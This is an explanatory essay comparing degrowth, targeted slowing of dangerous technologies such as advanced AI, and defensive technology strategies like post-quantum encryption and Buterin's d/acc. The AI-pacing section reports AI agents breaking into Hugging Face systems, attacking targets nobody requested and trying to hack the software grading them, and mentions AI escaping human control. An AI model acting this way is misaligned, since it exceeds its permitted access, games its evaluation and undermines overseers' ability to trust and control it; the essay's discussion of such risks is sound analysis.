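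| 1.7°C | 510 billion tonnes | 12 | 24 |
| 2°C | 1,035 billion tonnes | 24 | 48 |

Neither green growth nor degrowth looks likely to bring the whole world to zero emissions in seven years. Forty-eight years allows much more time, and the record of the 40 economies gives real grounds for hope of limiting warming to 2°C. Vogel and Hickel's paper is pessimistic largely because it uses a strict target and divides a small carbon budget equally among everyone in the world. Both choices are defensible, but they depend on judgments about what is safe and fair, which data on decoupling cannot settle.

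The degrowth case is stronger for materials such as metals, minerals and timber. Kallis and colleagues report that relative decoupling of GDP from material use is common, but that nobody has found sustained absolute decoupling. Clean sources can replace coal in a power station, but building houses still requires materials. But total tonnage is a crude measure of harm, since a tonne of gravel usually does less damage than a tonne of beef from cleared rainforest.

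### The quarrel over degrowth research

In *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), the economists Savin and van den Bergh examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "postgrowth" in the title. They found 17 that used a formal model, 31 that analysed quantitative data and 23 that analysed qualitative data, such as interviews. They classed the remaining 490, almost 90 per cent of the total, as opinion rather than analysis. They also found that few studies considered the economy as a whole.

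In *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, Parrique (2024) objects that searching by title leaves out much of the best work. One omitted study compared growth and degrowth scenarios for France and used the word "degrowth" 32 times, but not in its title. Julia Steinberger, who led a large degrowth project, made the same criticism. Her team had published 33 papers, about half of them with data or models, and by her account only two would have qualified. Parrique also thinks it absurd to call theory mere opinion, since most of Keynes's work would then count as opinion.

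He is right about the sample, so the figure of 90 per cent is weak evidence about the quality of the whole field. But better sampling would not answer van den Bergh's more basic question, which is why anyone should target production rather than pollution. He thinks governments should adopt strict climate policies and accept whatever happens to GDP. Advocates of degrowth reply that strict policies are easier to carry out when demand is lower. Savin and van den Bergh answer that people turned to degrowth partly because voters would not support strict climate policies, and they ask why voters would support something more demanding.

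### Poor countries, voters and investment

Another common objection is that degrowth would keep poor people poor. Advocates of degrowth propose it only for rich countries, and Kallis and colleagues say that poor countries should increase production as much as they need to give everyone a decent life. They also argue that rich countries take labour and materials from poor ones through unequal trade, so lower consumption in Europe would leave more for people elsewhere. But many poor countries rely on exports to rich ones to provide jobs and repay debts. Kallis and colleagues admit that falling demand could hurt these countries unless governments prepare for it, and that researchers have yet to work out suitable policies. The objection is therefore wrong about the aim of degrowth, but it has some force against any country adopting degrowth now.

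Politics may be the greatest obstacle. Kallis and colleagues cite surveys in which most Europeans favour post-growth, but agreeing with an idea in a survey is much easier than voting for a maximum income or fewer flights. Savin and van den Bergh found few studies on public support, and most of those concluded that degrowth was not feasible. A country that went first might also lose investors and influence abroad. Kallis and colleagues suggest that several countries could act together and penalize those that stay out, but they acknowledge that researchers know little about how such a change could happen. According to *Principles for a post-growth scenario of ambitious mitigation and high human well-being*, a paper in Nature Climate Change, post-growth plans face weaker technological obstacles than growth plans do, but stronger political and cultural opposition. Degrowth thus relies on political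 change instead of new inventions, and its advocates haven't shown that this is safer.

The objection to degrowth most relevant to technological progress is about money. RethinkX, a think tank that expects new technology to cut emissions quickly, argues in *Is degrowth a solution to the climate crisis?* (2026) that a shrinking economy stifles innovation and destroys the resources innovation needs. Vogel and Hickel reply that if companies made fewer cars and cruise ships, the workers, factories and steel could go into clean energy, and public money could pay for the change. This seems right for technologies that people already know they want. Solar panels became cheap as manufacturers sold more of them, and that market would keep growing under degrowth.

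However, nobody can protect an invention that nobody has thought of yet. A smaller economy would probably collect less tax and support fewer researchers in fields that no planner considers urgent, so it might miss a useful vaccine or a better battery. Governments could make up for this by spending a larger share of national income on research, so degrowth would not necessarily slow technological progress overall.

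### Degrowth and artificial intelligence

The post-growth researchers Matthias Schmelzer and Steffen Lange applied degrowth to artificial intelligence in "The case for AI degrowth", a 2026 article in Nature Human Behaviour that the campaigners at DegrowthUK (2026) shared. They had already argued in *Beyond Growth* (Lange and Schmelzer, 2025) that digital technology offers no realistic way to make economic growth sustainable. The Jevons paradox is one reason to take that claim seriously, since more efficient chips make AI cheaper to run and companies may respond by running much more of it.

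Others connect growth with existential risk. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI is likely to be more dangerous if it is developed in an economy built around growth. One of their remedies is to replace optimizing with "satisficing", which means settling for a good enough result instead of seeking the best possible one. Otchere makes the same point more bluntly, describing a few technology elites gambling with everyone's future.

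Companies compete for profit, so weakening that motive would presumably make them hurry less. But governments that want AI for their armed forces would still compete with each other. The United States built the atomic bomb to win a war, and the Soviet Union, which had no private investors to satisfy, built one four years later.

### Which global risks lower production would reduce

Of the global risks, climate change is the one that lower production in rich countries would help with most. According to CSIRO, the United States, the European Union and Japan together produce about 21.5 per cent of fossil emissions. If all three halved theirs, world emissions would fall by about 11 per cent, or somewhat more if the cut included emissions from making their imports. That would be substantial, but most of the remaining reduction would have to come from countries that degrowth's advocates expect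 to keep growing, and those countries would need clean technology to achieve it.

The loss of species may be a better case for degrowth. People destroy habitats mainly to farm, log and mine, and rich countries import much of what comes from that land. Eating less industrial meat would free a lot of land and might also reduce the risk of a natural pandemic, since influenza spreads easily among crowded animals.

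Nuclear weapons have little to do with how much an economy produces. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, although the world economy has grown enormously. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, built its own. Vogel and Hickel include weapons among the things to produce less of, but that would leave the existing warheads in place. Eliminating those requires agreements between governments.

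Degrowth would do even less about engineered pathogens. A laboratory uses very little energy or steel, so a country could halve its use of both and still have every laboratory it has today. The recipes for ruin that Nielsen worries about would be dangerous because they were cheap. To reduce this risk, people would have to restrict particular experiments and materials or build better defences, and shrinking the economy would do neither by itself.

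Degrowth could even make some of these dangers worse. Kallis and colleagues warn that economies which depend on growth can become unstable when it stops, and that governments have long used growth to calm disputes over who gets what. Andreessen similarly fears that people without growth will fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Degrowth's advocates would prevent such fights by sharing wealth more equally. They are right that a planned contraction need not resemble a depression. It also need not bring the permanent technological stagnation that some economists think would eventually make catastrophe certain. But a nuclear power that attempted degrowth and failed could become poorer and more unstable while keeping all its warheads.

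## The view that single dangerous technologies should be slowed

People who favour targeted slowing would let nearly all research go ahead at full speed and hold back the few technologies whose first serious failure could kill everyone. This is close to the reverse of degrowth, which could shrink a whole economy and leave every virus laboratory open. Most of them are as grateful for technology in general as the optimists are. But they argue that trial and error, which made cars and medicines safer, is no use against an accident that leaves no survivors, so a technology that could cause one should wait until people know how to handle it.

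Under this view, somebody has to decide which technologies are dangerous enough to slow. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wanted people to give up whole fields of research. Most supporters of targeted slowing now name fewer targets, and in 2026 they have argued mainly about advanced AI.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy.

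His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means three features of the present world:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
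- Countries have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers some disasters that humanity would survive. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

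He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| What changes | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want to |
| Attacking first becomes attractive | Weapons that let whichever side strikes first escape almost unharmed | Governments afraid of an attack |
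| Small harms add up | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Ordinary people, each for a small gain |
| A hidden danger causes an accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Researchers who mean no harm |

The builders of the atomic bomb worried about something like the last case. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the surrounding air or water. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and 8 million at most. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the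 first.

### Why repair comes too late

Bostrom uses a thought experiment about nuclear weapons to explain why he doubts that people could deal with a black ball after drawing it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a student could instead have made one at home from glass and metal.

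Szilard would have wanted to keep the idea secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the idea. If the government banned nuclear physics, the physicists it put out of work would wonder why, and some would guess. Scientists abroad would find the idea for themselves. After the first few cities burned, governments might be willing to confiscate all glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around for decades. Nobody could recall the idea the way a company recalls a dangerous drug, because there would be no record of who had it.

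Punishment would not deter everyone either. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the consequences, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Halving their number would reduce the risk only slightly, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. A future technology might let one person kill a million people or everybody alive, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step in the range of possible numbers of attackers required as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so if the range is three to six steps wide, the risk falls by 5 to 10 per cent.

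He nevertheless rejects a general halt to technology. It would require almost everyone in the world to stop inventing, and success would mean permanent stagnation. He instead supports giving up "particularly perilous directions of advancement". One is laser isotope separation, which might enrich uranium with less energy and in a smaller plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear electricity would hardly compensate for making secret bomb programmes easier.

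Delaying a dangerous technology can help even if somebody will eventually invent it. A dangerous biological technique might at first require rare equipment and trained staff. While it does, laboratories could screen the people they hire, and others could prepare for when the technique becomes easy. But if defence always remains harder than attack, a delay only postpones the disaster. For such cases Bostrom considers far stronger policing and global governance. He imagines a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, which most people would accept only as a last resort.

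### The reply that dangers have antidotes

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending free and rapid research, offers other remedies. It argues that whether a technology is a black ball depends on which technologies people already have. An easy way to build a nuclear bomb would not be a black ball if people already knew how to make cities withstand nuclear explosions. Most dangers also have several possible antidotes. Governments could guard against bioterrorism by watching laboratories, but cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or a genetically strengthened immune system might also work. Greater wealth helps too, because it makes precautions affordable.

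The essay concludes that more people should draw from the urn at once, because a danger and its antidote may then turn up together. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that an urn holds ten balls, one of them black and one of them its only antidote, and that people draw them in random order:

| Balls drawn at a time | Chance that the antidote comes before the danger or with it |
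|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 100% |

The effect is small unless people draw a large share of the balls in the urn at once. The example also treats an antidote as useful as soon as it is invented. An attacker needs only one working sample of a virus, while defenders must make and distribute billions of doses of vaccine. If scientists invented both on the same day, the world would still be in danger for months or years.

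Some dangers may also have no antidote. The essay suggests that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, and infers that each black ball almost certainly has an antidote. That doesn't follow, because the white balls could all be things like kitchen gadgets and card games, which would not protect anyone from a virus. The essay also assumes that a world with every possible technology would be safe. Bostrom leaves this open, and suspects, for example, that there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons.

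The essay is more convincing about how governments could go wrong in slowing a technology. If the United States or the United Nations banned laser enrichment, companies such as GE and Hitachi, which would use it for power stations, would presumably obey. North Korea might not, in which case the ban would hold back the peaceful use more than the dangerous one. Officials could also misjudge which technologies are dangerous, or write rules so broad that they delay technologies that would protect against them. These are good reasons to slow only technologies that are plainly dangerous and that inspectors can find. The essay accepts that researchers may refuse to work on something obviously dangerous, and objects mainly to governments making that decision for everyone.

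*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also warns that a global surveillance state would probably create more existential risk than it removed. A reader commenting on the paper replies that it overstates Bostrom's position, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if somebody discovers a pathogen so deadly that a single malicious use could kill billions. Someone can also support delaying one technology without supporting mass surveillance.

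### The proposal to slow AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies improve the capabilities of the most advanced models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He doesn't want them to stop training models, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast".

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Nobody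 was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

An optimist could instead read the incident as the kind of small accident that engineers learn from. Amodei also wants engineers to learn from it, but he doubts they will have time before the agents become much more capable.

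His plan has three steps, which need not happen in this order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
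3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In December, Amodei reportedly said that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are consistent if he thinks such a freeze is very unlikely.

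Calls for a slowdown had been growing for months. The computer scientist Emma Pierson called for one in The Atlantic in June. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Four days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

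Amodei's main competitors also agreed with him, at least in public, on the day his essay appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, according to Gibson (2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

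Delaying one model is better evidence than publishing a post, but neither shows that these companies would give up much money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares his outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government can punish the bank. Amodei's later proposal for legislation partly meets this objection, if the law includes real penalties.

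Others think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, building the same systems more slowly makes sense. But if nobody yet knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, taking another year to build one may only delay the disaster by a year. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, fits the more pessimistic view. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but Congress has not passed it.

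### What the extra time would be for

Amodei now believes that even one or two extra years of research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. The AI researcher Joshua Achiam complains that people who want a pause have no clear plan for the extra time, and Amodei used to think much the same. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, AI models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, and Amodei calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

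In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith lists restraint as one of three things developers need, along with progress on safety and the ability to evaluate risks. Restraint does not make a technology safe by itself, and it is worth having mainly if people use the extra time to work on the other two.

Governments also need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A legislature can easily spend four years on one bill, and in the four years before that essay, AI models went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the largest AI companies.

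Achiam's complaint is strongest against a pause with no stated end. If Teller's colleagues had been unsure whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they could have waited for a calculation to settle the question. No single calculation will show that an AI model is safe. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that a company has taken adequate time, but it is hard to decide how much time is adequate. Still, if researchers know too little to say what a year of delay would achieve, they also can't say that going ahead is safe.

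### Rivals who keep going

Bostrom imagines a variation on the story of the burning atmosphere, in which the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would kill everyone and needed ten more years to find out whether the danger was real. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway, fearing that Germany would not wait. Any government in that position can have good reason to go ahead, even though all of them would be better off if everyone stopped.

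The most common objection to slowing AI is that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. Amodei once made this objection himself. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he now believes that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The main one is to restrict exports of the advanced chips that AI requires. If American companies were a year ahead, they could spend nine months on safety and still be in front, as long as nobody stole their models in the meantime, but they could use that lead only once.

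Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI is worth. It is unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, which also depends on things like factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. If advanced AI could escape human control, winning the race might not leave the United States in control of anything. This weakens the case for racing but does not remove it, because each government may trust its own engineers to be more careful than the other side's.

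Chinese critics have called the proposal a Cold War tactic. It is easy to see why, since Amodei would keep the export controls and promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Much depends on what the two countries agree to limit:

- **The same speed for both.** The country that is behind stays behind, which suits the United States.
- **The same ceiling for both.** The country that is behind can catch up until it reaches the ceiling, which suits China.

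The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability arrive, which is closer to a ceiling on capability. Both kinds of agreement require each country to check what happens in the other's data centres. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful, but it would not let either country inspect the other's data centres.

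The rivalry objection is very strong against a long halt by one country, but much weaker against a delay shorter than that country's lead or an agreement that both sides can verify.

### Catching up after a pause

A pause may also achieve less than its length suggests. If governments banned companies from training more capable models for two years, factories would still make chips and researchers would still find better methods. When the ban ended, a company could train a far larger model straight away. AI might soon be as capable as it would have been without the pause, but it would get there in one jump, and people would have had no experience with the models in between.

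After a two-year pause, AI companies would probably not catch up completely to where they would have been without it. Engineers learn a lot from training each model, and investors would hesitate to pay for chips that nobody could use to train the next one. But companies could use the AI they already have to plan the next model during the pause, so they might catch up faster than companies in other fields would. If they did catch up completely, the pause would do harm, because the most dangerous models would arrive on the same date as they would have without it, and safety researchers would have spent the two years studying weaker ones.

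Amodei's version partly avoids this problem, because companies would keep building and studying better models in smaller steps. His speed limit on recursive self-improvement is especially important, since a rule that only delayed the release of finished models would let a company use them privately to design their successors.

Progress in other technologies can also weaken a delay. If governments banned one dangerous experiment on viruses for ten years, machines that make DNA would get cheaper and better in the meantime, so the experiment would be easier when the ban ended. Bostrom therefore advises people to think twice before speeding up either the experiments or the machines. This caution makes a delay more effective but less targeted, because biologists also use the machines to develop vaccines and medicines.

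### Cures that come later

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, slowing AI by a year could lead to a great many deaths. Andreessen objects to any slowdown for this reason. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) also opposes the proposal.

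Delaying AI by a year would not necessarily delay every cure by a year. Under Amodei's plan, medical researchers could continue to use existing models. New drugs also have to go through trials on patients, which often take years no matter how quickly the drugs are designed. But slowing AI would delay any cure that depends on a model nobody has built yet. Amodei expects enormous benefits from more capable AI, so he has to accept that patients would lose something by waiting for it.

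A slower start could still bring some benefits sooner. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the slogan "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power gives this idea some support. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear energy, and the country closed all its reactors within a few years, although the accident was in the Soviet Union. A serious AI accident could lead frightened voters to demand much stricter limits than pacing.

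How much the objection matters depends on the technology. Few patients would benefit from laser enrichment of uranium, so slowing it would do very little harm. Slowing AI could do a lot of harm, and the people harmed would not always be the people who benefit. Someone with a year to live may reasonably want AI companies to hurry, while a healthy thirty-year-old wants them to take their time, even if the two agree exactly about the risks.

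## The view that protective technologies should come first

Slowing a useful technology harms the people who were waiting for it. People who would put protective technologies first hope to do less of this harm by speeding up those technologies, either alongside or instead of slowing dangerous ones. The main weakness of their approach is that somebody has to predict which technologies will protect people and which will endanger them.

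### Slowing the bad and speeding the good

According to Sandberg, the first people to try this approach may have been the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in ancient China, who taught cities how to withstand sieges in the hope of making wars of aggression impractical. Bostrom named it "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that governments probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little damage, but it would not be enough for tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the natural environment, since one breach could be fatal.

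Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order, than over whether they arrive at all. He therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, for example, he would promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban, like a lock on a house, is worth having even if it won't stop someone determined.

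In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and three colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They recommended looking at a range of technologies together, because one can change how dangerous another is. Their model was clean energy, which lets people burn less coal and oil. They offered the approach as one way to generate options and did not intend it to replace other kinds of regulation.

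Sandberg's own chapter concentrates on speeding up protection, partly because every ban he examined had leaks, and partly because researchers welcome new funding and fight cuts. He distinguishes three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that require a code.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it can do, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
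- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal power station.

The locks on nuclear weapons were less effective than they sound. Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented them, took many years to use them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features added late often do little good.

### If people invent everything in the end

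Bostrom also holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, unless research effectively stops. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, quotes his argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it still matters when people develop a technology, who develops it and in what circumstances. He adds that scientists often call it futile to cut a field's funding because somebody else will do the work, but they almost never use the same argument against an increase.

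Suppose that a dangerous technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each year that people lack protection from it. The total risk is about 18 per cent if the protection arrives twenty years after the technology, and zero if it arrives first and works perfectly. The order in which the two are developed therefore affects the chance of survival, even if the same technologies would eventually exist either way.

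In Sandberg's example of vaccines and sea voyages, the protection came about three centuries late. Europeans reached the Americas in 1492 and brought smallpox and other diseases that killed millions of people. Edward Jenner first tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796. But inventing a vaccine does not require ocean-going ships, and Chinese documents from as early as 1549 describe an older form of protection, deliberately infecting people with a mild case of smallpox. The method may be several centuries older than those documents.

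Sandberg is probably too confident that earlier vaccines would have prevented the great epidemics. Someone would have had to carry the vaccine across the Atlantic and give it to people whose land the invaders wanted. A smallpox vaccine also would not have protected them against measles. But Spain sent the vaccine to its American colonies in 1803, only a few years after Jenner's discovery, so an earlier invention would plausibly have saved a great many lives.

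Sandberg also imagines a world in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons, so that some people might have been living away from Earth when nuclear war became possible. This example is less convincing, because the same rockets can carry warheads.

### Encryption that quantum computers cannot break

Cryptographers are trying to put a protective technology in place before the danger arrives. When someone logs in to a bank, their computer and the bank's use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and check digital signatures. The usual methods rely on problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states, could solve them quickly. Someone with such a computer could then read private messages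 and forge signatures.

The remedy is to base encryption on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. According to Caballar's *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asked researchers for such methods in 2016. It published the first three standards in August 2024 and the final version of its plan for adopting them on 27 October 2026. The US government's most sensitive systems are due to change how they agree on encryption keys by 2030 and how they produce digital signatures by 2031, and the rest of the government by 2035, according to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026). The deadline for new purchases for national security systems is 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography*.

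Nobody has yet demonstrated a quantum computer that can break these codes. Google's researchers estimate that a machine with 500,000 physical qubits could break a common type of encryption in 18 minutes, while the company's Willow chip has 105 (Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*). The researchers warn against expecting progress to be gradual. Google plans to finish its own switch to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029.

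Encryption that resists quantum computers has to be in use well before those computers exist, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital switches to the new encryption in 2031 and must keep patients' records secret for 20 years. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until 2051, so the hospital is safe only if nobody builds a code-breaking quantum computer before then. If somebody builds one in 2040, everything a spy recorded between 2020 and 2031 becomes readable too early, even though the hospital switched nine years before the computer was built.

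The new methods also have drawbacks. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, compares a common type of 384-byte signature with a quantum-safe one of 2,420 bytes. He warns that the larger size could cause problems where there is little room for data, as in satellite navigation or messages between cars.

Adoption of post-quantum cryptography is uneven. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, follows official dates in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier dates. But Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat*, reports that many businesses have not prepared and that experts have begun to talk about limiting the damage.

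This is good evidence that people can prepare a defence before a danger exists, and they did it without slowing quantum computing. But the case is unusually favourable, because Shor described the attack decades before anyone could carry it out and much of the defence is software. Even so, eight years passed between NIST's request and the first standards, and the US government expects to take another eleven to finish adopting them. Defenders are unlikely to get that much notice of a new virus.

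### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that 20 laboratories have each discovered how to make a dangerous virus, and each decides separately whether to publish the method. Publishing would be a mistake, and each well-meaning laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of recognising this. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one publishes. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this problem the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can act for everybody, so that the most mistaken member determines the outcome.

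Sandberg points out that the curse becomes a blessing when the action is a good one. Imagine a promising vaccine project that most funders fail to appreciate, so that each has only a 20 per cent chance of supporting it. With 20 funders, the project will almost certainly find money:

| People deciding separately | Chance that somebody publishes the dangerous method | Chance that somebody funds the vaccine |
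|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Blocking a technology requires nearly everyone to cooperate, whereas one determined funder can start a protective project. This is a strong reason to expect that speeding up good technologies will work better than blocking bad ones, at least when many people are able to develop the bad ones.

However, starting a project is only part of the work. One foundation may be able to pay for the invention of a vaccine, but it would need governments' help to vaccinate the world. The blessing also depends on the funder being right that the project is protective. Sandberg mentions vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, which might control disease cheaply but could also be dangerous. In that case the blessing becomes a curse, because a laboratory can release such a vaccine even if it is the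 only one in 20 that thinks doing so is wise.

Laboratories can weaken the curse by sharing what they know before anyone acts. The calculation above assumes that they judge independently, so it overstates the risk in fields where researchers talk to each other.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and thinks that even ten years of delay can be extremely harmful. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not be enough to set the right direction.

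He agrees with optimists that "version N+1" of civilization's technology often fixes a problem caused by "version N", but he says this "requires intentional human effort". He gives the examples of the ozone layer, which governments signed a treaty to protect, and solar panels, which became good because people who worried about the climate spent decades improving and paying for them. On this view, past fixes justify confidence only if people keep making the effort.

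Buterin calls his approach "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the d also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He wants people to build technologies that make defending easier than attacking, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other. Switzerland could leave a lot of power to its provinces partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. A country that is easy to attack is more likely to end up under a strong ruler who promises protection.

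Most of his proposals are for modest equipment. He would clean indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, look for new diseases in sewage, make computers harder to hack, and help towns feed and power themselves if a war cuts off their supplies. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines an outbreak in 2042. Filters have already made the air much safer, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. About 60 per cent of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected, which is enough to make the disease die out within two months without forcing anyone to do anything. Most of the technologies he describes exist in some form.

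It is less clear who would pay for protective technologies. Nielsen observes that markets are very good at producing safety when customers notice the danger at once. After three of the first commercial jets, the de Havilland Comets, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when a danger is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people, as most global risks are. Buterin accepts that many defensive projects will need public or charitable money. There is some private interest too. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, has launched a programme for defensive technology.

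*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* questions whether the approach can last. It relies on people admiring those who build defensive technology and disapproving of those who don't, and few cultures have maintained such values for centuries against strong incentives. This is a serious problem if one attack could end civilization, because the values would have to last for as long as people can build weapons capable of such an attack.

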